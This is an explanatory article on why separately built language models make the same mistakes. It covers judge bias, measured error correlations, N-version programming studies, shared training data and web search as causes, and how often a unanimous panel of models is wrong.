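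Suppose a judge model marks answers by whether they match its own. The judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60%. Both miss 15% of the questions, and on three-fifths of those they choose the same wrong option. The judge gives the weaker model 9 points for these wrong answers and takes away 5 points for questions that only the weaker model got right, so the weaker model scores 64%, four points too high. If the two models' errors were unrelated and each question had four options, the score would be about 51%, so the inflation comes entirely from shared errors. A model that answered everything correctly would score only 80%, because the judge would mark it wrong on every question the judge missed.

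Goel and colleagues found the same bias when judges read free-text answers and decided whether each was right. They used nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct 71% of the time and the large Llama 3.1 model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores. This link was weaker but still present after accounting for each model's true accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

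### Do current models still share errors?

Most of this evidence predates the assistants that people now use. The newest models in Goel and colleagues' set, such as Falcon3 and Llama 3.3, date from late 2024, and the set contained no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. In their résumé experiment, Kim and colleagues counted an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet among the latest models.

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) mainly studies how models respond when users push back on their answers. It was published in September 2026, but the seven models it tested include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier. On its 555 four-option questions, two models gave the same answer 70.5% of the time on average, and their mean error correlation was 0.285. By the formula in the previous section, the seven models are equivalent to 2.58 independent votes.

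The average error correlation of 0.285 probably understates how much those models' mistakes overlap, because the highest possible correlation is lower when models differ in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 95% of the time and the small Mistral 7B about 63%. Even if Mistral missed every question that Gemini missed, their error correlation would be at most 0.29, because Mistral makes many other mistakes.

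Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested more recent models. He started with a panel of 15, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later expanded it to 67, including GPT-5.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers a different task, in which each model picks the better of two answers. The table gives the mean error correlation from these studies.

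| Source | Test | Models | Mean error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nee and colleagues | Four-option questions in eight subjects | 7 | 0.29 |
| Chen | Mix of four older tests | 15 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 15 | 0.38 |
| Chen | Open-ended competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 |
| Chen | Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 |
| Chen | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |

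At a correlation of 0.25, the voter's five assistants would be equivalent to 2.5 independent votes, and at 0.53 they would be equivalent to 1.6. The correlation varies too much between subjects for one figure to describe language models in general. Chen's tests are also small, with 63 programming problems and 100 to 200 questions in each test given to the 15-model panel. The science result leaves out some of the newest models because he reached his budget limit before they had answered every question.

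Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. In Chen's 15-model panel, the average error correlation on the mixed tests was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no reduction on RewardBench, where the average error correlation was 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies.

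The measured correlation also depends on the formula used. For mathematics, Chen obtained 0.53 from the plain record of right and wrong answers, but 0.78 with a tetrachoric correlation. That method assumes that each right or wrong result reflects a hidden continuous score, and estimates how strongly two models' hidden scores are correlated. Only the 0.53 belongs in the formula for the effective number of votes, because that formula uses right/wrong scores.

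### Hard questions and tempting answers

Models can miss the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. If every model were right 95% of the time on half of a test and 65% of the time on the other half, this difference in difficulty alone would give their errors a correlation of 0.14.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why better models had more similar errors. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and calculated CAPA within each group. CAPA stayed about the same across the groups, rising slightly for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty didn't explain the trend.

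The voter sees five matching wrong answers whether her assistants erred together because the measure is hard to understand or because they learned the same falsehood, so the cause makes no difference to her. But difficulty matters to researchers who want to know whether the models themselves are alike.

Another possible explanation is that one wrong option attracts almost every model. Kim and colleagues calculated their chance figures by assuming that a model that misses a question is equally likely to choose any wrong option, but they acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) removed the passages from nine reading-comprehension questions and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly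 favoured some answers when he removed the question too and told it to choose from the list.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts its measure of shared error for questions where many models choose the same wrong answer. For each pair of models, the researchers use all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a particular question match, and count only the matches beyond that rate. This shows which pairs are unusually alike, but it also removes any mistake that all the models tend to make. If every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer, the adjusted measure would show nothing unusual, so someone taking a vote among models would learn more from the unadjusted figure.

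Models also make the same errors on questions without answer options, so tempting options can't fully explain the pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83 across all 105 pairs of models. A few items with extreme magnitudes inflated that figure, and calculations less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. The models erred in the same direction on the same quantities. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on an item, its separate attempts at the item were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03).

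### What counts as the right answer

Shared errors are judged against a reference, usually a label that a person supplied. If the label is wrong, every model whose answer differs from it will seem to have made the same mistake.

In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, models tended to make similar errors. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, which makes 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves, subtracted their rating from each model's, and measured how strongly these differences were correlated between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was 0.65, and it was higher when both models were more accurate. Whether the models came from the same company made no clear difference.

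But the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings. Even if the models had nothing in common, this would produce a correlation of 0.5 if the raters' quirks varied as much as the models' own errors, and 0.65 if they varied nearly twice as much. Kim and colleagues note that judgments of fit are subjective, and the raters could account for much of the 0.65 correlation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". It gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and those forecasters did not answer the same questions.

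A high correlation here may mostly reflect uncertainty about the future. Suppose two forecasters know whether each event has a 30% or a 70% chance, and their forecasts differ from those figures only by small independent amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. When a 30% event happens, both forecasts are far too low. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of about 0.95, even though neither has made a serious mistake. Showing that models share more error than this uncertainty makes unavoidable would require comparing them with people on the same questions.

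Models can also appear to share an error because they all answered a slightly different question from the one being scored. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tests whether language models can supply useful starting guesses for a statistical analysis, such as how strongly each of several factors affects an outcome. Errors from Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 across 34 such guesses. The scoring used each factor's effect with the others held fixed, while the models' guesses leaned towards its overall association with the outcome. Removing this mismatch lowered the correlations on the real datasets, but they remained high on a randomised test.

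The voter's question could have the same problem. If a measure cut a tax rate but widened what the rate applied to, one person might say the tax went down and another that it went up. If five assistants all took "the tax" to mean the rate, their answers would match, and she might count them as right or wrong depending on what she had meant.

In the simplest case, models appear to make the same mistake because the answer key is wrong. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer to each question. The actual share was spread roughly evenly across questions, from 23% to 100%.

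On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. On six of these, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley calls such questions exceptional. A handful of faulty questions hardly affects his overall results, because a typical pair of models in his data both missed about 4,600 questions.

His pairwise comparisons suggest less overlap in errors than Kim and colleagues found on Hugging Face. Every pair gave matching wrong answers more often than expected by chance, but the typical excess was roughly 6 percentage points, compared with about 30 on Hugging Face's similar set of questions. The two leaderboards used different models and collected answers differently, which may explain part of the gap.

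A scoring program that marks long answers as wrong would make wordy models appear to share errors. Chen's first program identified each model's answer by its first letter and misread wordy replies, which threw one model's accuracy off by 26 percentage points and the average model's by 5. He rescored everything with a better program before reporting his results.

### Do stronger models really make more similar mistakes?

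Faulty questions distort the results more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of them with a wrong answer key, and be given to two models whose real mistakes are unrelated. If each model gives the truly correct answer 70% of the time, the two give the same answer on 38% of the questions marked wrong for both, which is close to the 33% expected by chance. If each is truly correct 95% of the time, the figure is 87%, because nearly all of the questions marked wrong for both have a faulty key. Their error correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.27. The stronger pair seems to make the same mistake far more often, but most of these shared mistakes are right answers that the key marks wrong.

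Chen's results partly fit this explanation. The same 15 models had an error correlation of 0.46 on the older, easier tests, where the best model scored 92%, and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro, where the best scored 85%. Chen warns that tests on which models score near the maximum inflate the correlation. But the two sets of questions also differ in format and subject, so accuracy may not be the only reason the correlations differ.

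Faulty answer keys don't seem to account for most of the overlap elsewhere. In the study of numerical estimates, the researchers flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the key, but removing them changed the average error per item by only about 5%. Those were small models that made plenty of real mistakes, so the check is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* offers a better test of whether accuracy explains the effect. On RewardBench, the leading models were more accurate than openly available models and shared more of their remaining errors, as would be expected if some labels were wrong. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, most of their accuracy advantage disappeared, but a group of GPT, Claude and Grok models still had an error correlation 0.29 higher than that of the open models. If a few faulty labels were the whole explanation, the gap in error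 correlation should have shrunk along with the gap in accuracy. The errors of a group of Gemini models overlapped about as much as those of the open models. Because the labels in such datasets record judgments about which answer is better, the GPT, Claude and Grok models may have shared a different standard rather than a mistake.

At least one result goes in the opposite direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks and scored how far their responses deviated from the ideal. Claude and Gemini scored best, and their scores had a correlation of 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is only one pair of models, and the scores measure deviation rather than whether answers were right, but the result shows that good models don't have to resemble each other.

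Stronger models probably do make more similar mistakes, but the published figures are likely to exaggerate the trend for the very best models, because many of their few remaining errors may come from faulty test questions. Researchers would have to recheck the questions that the best models miss together to measure the exaggeration. Shared errors on faulty questions should worry someone relying on a vote among models less than real shared mistakes, because the models that agreed on the faulty questions were often right.

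## Why do separately built models err alike?

Engineers met the same problem in ordinary software. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed making programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running every version on each input, and using the majority output. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. If the programmers make different mistakes, the other versions will outvote any one that fails. Some engineers also argued that testers could accept any output on which two versions agreed, without working out the right answer themselves. The voter makes the same inference when two of her assistants agree.

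The inference is safe only if separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program, part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program read radar points, checked fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

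Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result. One program from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California, Irvine both failed on 325 inputs, when their separate failure rates would predict about two if the failures were unrelated. The students had independently made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not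 in a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program with this mistake failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another program with the mistake failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They cautioned that they had tested versions of only one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

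Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, tools in which a language model writes and tests code. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 test cases. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

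Most of the failing programs had trouble with two of the fifteen conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them computed the circle that passes through all three points, which for a flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' tools. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

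When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Voting removed the worst program's 10,469 failures, because no other program shared most of them. But nearly a third of the trios still failed, some on 419 inputs, because two members with the same mistake outvote the third.

### Some questions are harder for everyone

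A year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* how people working separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. They considered all the programmers who might write a given program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. If you pick two of these programmers independently at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)².

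Suppose the program receives only two inputs, equally often. One programmer in 100 gets the first wrong, and 19 in 100 get the second wrong. A randomly chosen program therefore fails 10% of the time, and if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 1% of the time. The actual figure is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 0.0181

or 1.81%, almost twice as often. If you see one program fail, the input was almost certainly the hard one (a 95% chance), so the chance that the other program fails too rises from 10% to 18%.

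In general,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.0081. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unreasonable to expect in most applications. The varying-difficulty panel described earlier works the same way, with questions in place of inputs.

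Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of their illustrations, no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, and the average program fails only twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs in the illustration are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

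The formula assumes that all the builders find the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to builders who use deliberately different methods, as Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

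The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative when one tends to fail where the other does well. Suppose method A has the failure rates above, 1% and 19%, and method B has them reversed. Each program still fails 10% of the time, but both fail together only 0.19% of the time, about a fifth as often as independent programs would. Popov and Littlewood thought that a negative covariance was possible but unlikely with real methods.

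So an assistant from another company is worth consulting for the voter to the extent that it tends to get different questions wrong. But language models share many things that Knight and Leveson's students did not, and each of these could make the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Learning from the same text

If a false claim is common on the web, it will appear many times in the training data of any model trained on a large sample of the web. A 2022 test called TruthfulQA showed that models reproduce falsehoods that are common among people, as Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Those models are long out of date, and the result doesn't establish that overlapping text causes today's models to share errors, because they also overlap in design and training methods.

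Krestnikov's own experiments are better evidence about cause, because he wrote the training text himself. He paired each of 5,000 mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. The incorrect solutions contained random errors in one version of the text and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. He trained small language models from scratch on each version and measured the probability they gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its text would score 50%.

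The largest of Krestnikov's four original models leaned modestly towards the truth when the errors were random, scoring 59.0%, but scored only 48.8% when the errors followed a false rule. The second score fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text is more probable. The three smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case. The gap persisted in a second series of models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with a false rule.

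The correct solution's share also fell when the false solutions didn't follow a single rule. In another condition, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, so the model could learn which wrong answer to expect. The correct solution's share was between 43% and 45%, although the model still gave it more probability than the specific wrong answer in the text.

The models also failed to favour the truth over consistent falsehoods in real prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on an even mixture of true and altered paragraphs, the models favoured the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. When a falsehood is as consistent as the truth, the models favour whichever is more common in the training text. In the mathematics text, the model preferred the false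 solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

The models did, however, favour the truth over one kind of false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, meaning it takes less information to describe. The current version keeps that idea as a motivation but withdraws the experiments that seemed to support it. It also makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

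Krestnikov's results plausibly apply to a panel of models, though he didn't compare one trained model's mistakes with another's. If thousands of people each misread a ballot measure differently, models trained on their posts have no single wrong answer to learn. But if a campaign persuades them all to repeat the same misreading, every model trained on those posts will learn it.

### Learning from one another

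The simplest reason for two models to share errors is that one is built on the other, or both are built on a third. A company can tune an openly available model for its own product instead of paying for pretraining. The product has a new name but keeps much of what the original model learned. Kim and colleagues found a link between shared base architecture and shared wrong answers, which fits this explanation but is only a correlation.

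Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which researchers call distillation when the aim is to pass on the other model's abilities. The new model then learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Krestnikov's results suggest that such mistakes would be hard to filter out, because a model's mistakes can be very consistent, as GPT-4o's sometimes were in Bradley's experiment. Two companies that trained on the same model's answers could therefore end up with models that make the same mistakes, even if the companies had nothing else in common. Researchers could test this inference by training some models on answers from one source model and others on answers from several, then comparing how many mistakes the models in each group share.

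A developer that avoids distillation may still train its model on other models' answers by accident, because people post them on web pages that later enter the training text.

Tuning on human preferences could also make models more alike. For example, several developers may train on the published compar:IA votes, which would teach their models to please the same visitors. If those visitors prefer a confident answer to an admission of doubt, the models may all learn to guess confidently about a measure they know little about.

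The evidence that tuning makes models more alike is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, who found that a language model's code varied less than the code it was trained on. Models tuned on human feedback lost more variety, and changing the prompt or the randomness of the output didn't restore it. But the study concerns variety within a single model. Each company's tuning could narrow its model's answers in a different direction, making each model more predictable without making the models more alike.

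Models may also err alike because they process text in similar ways internally. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its next word from them. Kim and colleagues cite two findings from 2025. One team showed that one model's representations can be translated into another's. Another found that different models have similar internal activity at similar depths in their layers of computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that this similarity could explain why errors overlap, but they didn't test it.

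Similar representations may result from the other causes rather than being a separate one, since models that learn from the same text can be expected to organise it similarly. They may also be a sign that both models have learned something true, just as two accurate maps of a city resemble each other. To show that similar representations cause shared errors, researchers would have to make two models' representations less alike without changing their training text or accuracy, and find that their mistakes overlapped less.

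### Reading the same page

All of these causes act before the voter types her question, but web search can cause shared errors afterwards. Even models that learned from completely different text can make the same error if they read the same misleading page. Searching can also lead them to agree on the right answer, if they all find the official text and read it correctly.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested how a misleading passage affects a model's answers. They asked Llama 3.3 from Meta, GLM-4.7-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B questions about common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment. Before answering, a model might read a passage that supported a wrong answer, a true passage that supported the right one, an irrelevant passage or meaningless filler. Because the researchers chose which passage the model read,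 they could attribute changes in its accuracy to the passage.

A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages and filler usually changed it by 6 points at most, and a relevant true passage raised accuracy. Rewriting the false claims in other styles, including rumour, propaganda and satire, made little difference, and no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third.

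The same passages misled all three models, which is the result most relevant to a panel. On the common-sense questions, passages that GPT-OSS wrote lowered accuracy by 33 points for Llama and by 50 for both GLM and GPT-OSS itself. These figures are each model's total loss, so they don't show how often the models missed the same question.

Becker and colleagues also formed groups of three and gave the false passage to one, two or all three members. The members were copies of one model, so these groups were less varied than the voter's panel. In some groups, the members answered separately and then voted. In others, they debated first, reading one another's answers over several rounds. These tests used only the passages that two judge models had verified as misleading, which were also the most damaging.

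When one member of the group had read the false passage, debating was no better than voting separately, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. In a separate vote, the two members who hadn't read the passage could outvote the one who had, but in a debate that member sometimes persuaded them. Its answer spread much more often when it spoke last than when it spoke first.

When two or three members had read the false passage, debate often helped, by up to 24 points compared with a separate vote, but it didn't make up the loss. A group in which all three had read it ended 16 to 45 points below a single copy that had read nothing. Comparing more answers therefore protects the voter against a bad page that one assistant found, but much less against one that they all found.

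Becker and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Warning the models in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in groups that voted, with no measurable loss when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent, which listed unsupported claims before the vote, never improved accuracy. The warning's effect suggests that part of the damage comes from models trusting a passage more than they need to. Developers could reduce that trust without changing what the search finds.

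The leaderboard tests that provided much of the evidence on shared errors don't involve searching the web, so they can't show how often web pages lead assistants into the same mistake. The experiment can't show this either, because a model wrote its passages to mislead and the researchers supplied them directly. To measure it for news or elections, auditors would have to ask several commercial assistants the same questions at about the same time and record which pages each one used. They would also have to count the questions on which the assistants made the same mistake, because separate error rates wouldn't show that overlap.

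### What outsiders cannot check

Krestnikov could trace his models' mistakes to their training text because he controlled it. Outside researchers can't do this for the voter's assistants, because developers of commercial models rarely disclose what they trained on. They also may not disclose whether they trained a model on another model's answers or whose preferences they tuned it to match. Outside researchers can show that two models make the same mistakes, but they usually can't tell which of these factors caused them.

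The Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes. A shared base model would explain this, and training one model on the other's answers might too, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public information that would settle the question.

Comparing a wider range of products doesn't separate the causes either. Ron and colleagues varied the coding tool, the model and the programming language, and many programs still failed on the same inputs. They list shared training text, overlapping model ancestry and the specification given to every model among the possible influences on the result. They could tell from the faulty programs that many had chosen the wrong circle, but not whether the models had picked up that mistake from the same web pages, inherited it from a common ancestor or arrived at it separately because the problem is hard.

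Full disclosure would help explain shared errors, but not all of them, because such errors can occur even when models share no training data and none is derived from another. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs independently, yet they misjudged some of the same angles.

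## How often is a unanimous panel of models wrong?

We can measure the reliability of unanimous answers directly by giving a panel questions with known answers and counting its mistakes when every model agrees. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the questions tested language inference, which means deciding whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the statement that a measure would raise the cigarette tax by a dollar implies that smokers would pay more tax, contradicts the claim that the tax would stay the same, and leaves open whether the money would go to schools. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three sets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most popular human label as the right answer. In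 a fourth test, the models had to pick the better reply in each of 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

On the main set, MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If the models had erred independently, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, or once in 5,000. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest. They were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority answer when at least one model disagreed.

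Accuracy fell quickly as the vote became less lopsided:

| Vote | Items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% |

(On the other 111 items, each of the three labels got at least one vote.)

In the two invented panels described earlier, a lone dissenter should raise confidence in the majority if models sometimes copy a shared answer, and lower it if some questions are harder than others. Here, accuracy was 12 points lower with one dissenter than with none, which suggests that real panels are closer to the one whose questions vary in difficulty.

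The varying-difficulty formula also comes close to the second panel's totals. Given the nine models' average accuracy (67.5%) and error correlation (0.39), it predicts that all nine will be right on 288 items and all wrong on 47. The actual counts were 290 and 51. The copying formula predicts that all nine will be wrong on 127. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine missed, the models split between two wrong labels, so a user would have seen some disagreement.

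### The panel and its best member

By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine models were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones on the four tests.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent models | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

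The majority vote was 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote of independent models would have been. It was also less accurate than the best single model on three of the tests and matched it on the fourth. That comparison favors the single model, because Kohli could identify the best one only by checking every model against the right answers. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, so a user couldn't have picked one model in advance that was best on every test.

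As the formula implies, models beyond the first five added little, and some lowered accuracy. On MNLI, dropping any one of six models from the panel made the majority vote slightly more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

### How the independent benchmark worked

The figures for independent models come from a simulation. For each correct label, Kohli first recorded how often each model gave each possible label, which captures habits such as mistaking a neutral statement for a contradiction. Kohli did this separately for three groups of items, sorted by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them. The simulation then drew one vote at random from each of the nine models' records, independently of the others, and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times for every item.

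Hard items cause some overlap by themselves, but sorting the items into three groups by difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. Sorting them into ten groups explained 13.5%. On every set, at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained.

Kohli got the same result from a second check, which shuffled each model's mistakes among items that people had disagreed on about equally. This preserves each model's accuracy and the effect of item difficulty but breaks any other link between the models. The average error correlation was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.39.

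Both checks measure difficulty by how much people disagreed, but models may find different items difficult. Most models could fail an item that nearly every person finds obvious, and the simulation would count that as unexplained overlap. So the result rules out human disagreement as the main cause of the shared errors, but some items may still be hard for language models. If they are, we would expect the varying-difficulty formula to fit closely, as it does. The formula doesn't show whether such items are hard because they need careful reasoning or because the models share a bias.

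### Different companies, longer reasoning and cleverer votes

The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.60, GPT-4o and Claude 0.59, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 0.56. Pairs from different companies averaged 0.39, and pairs from the same company averaged only 0.05 higher. That difference is based on two same-company pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, those seven models were worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than an average group of seven.

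The company behind a model made a bigger difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product labels for online shops. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Some of the same-family pairs may have been one model with two prompts, which would widen the difference. Even with several families on the panel, the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

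Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap more. On MNLI, the error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46, the number of votes the panel was worth fell to 1.9, and its accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but didn't compare the models' reasoning. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference.

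Kohli tried three more sophisticated ways of combining the votes to recover some of the lost accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method, devised in 1979 for error-prone human raters, estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. It assumes conditional independence, so when most of the panel shares a mistake, it treats that mistake as correct and lowers the reliability estimates of the models that were right. On MNLI it did worse than a simple majority (70.7%). The best stable result on any test was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

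The second method gave more weight to models that had been more accurate on other items, and gained at most 0.2 points. The third, borrowed from the way investors spread risk, gave less weight to models whose errors overlapped. It closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. These two methods need questions with known answers, which the voter doesn't have.

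Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from this panel. Testing three methods isn't enough to prove that, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reached a similar practical result when it tested two rules for discounting shared errors. When the researchers planted errors shared by a group of judges, one rule picked out reliable answers 2 to 5 points better than a plain count of votes, but the other never beat it. On eight sets of factual questions, neither rule beat a plain majority.

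### How far to trust the nine-model study

The study has one author, and in all four tests, models choose among two or three options. Kohli notes that errors might overlap differently in open-ended writing. The more serious problem is that the "right" labels are disputable, because these items are known for dividing people. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine models missed, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "right" label. Across the 51, an average of 35% of people chose the panel's answer. Some of the 9.1% of unanimous answers counted as wrong are therefore probably reasonable minority readings rather than mistakes.

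Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On the 179 clear items, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench, which has a fixed right answer for each pair, they were worth 2.0. The models also shared a tendency to choose "contradiction". On 26 of the 51 items they all missed, most of them chose it when people hadn't, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

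*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had the same difficulty with a subjective standard. Three models labelled what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with one another at about 0.77 but with the final human labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. The study concludes that the models share a bias. But its two human raters had agreed at only about 0.59 before discussing their differences, so the models matched the final labels about as well as one rater had matched the other. Still, the models' high agreement would have made them seem far more reliable than they were to anyone who lacked the human labels.

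Kohli also reports that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. This estimate draws ten of the 100 human labels at random for each item and treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it describes ten labels from a crowd, not a fixed panel of ten people. The comparison also favours people in a way that is harder to fix, because the same 100 people supplied the answer key. If most of them misread an item, their misreading became the right answer, so the test could record errors that most models share but not errors that most people share.

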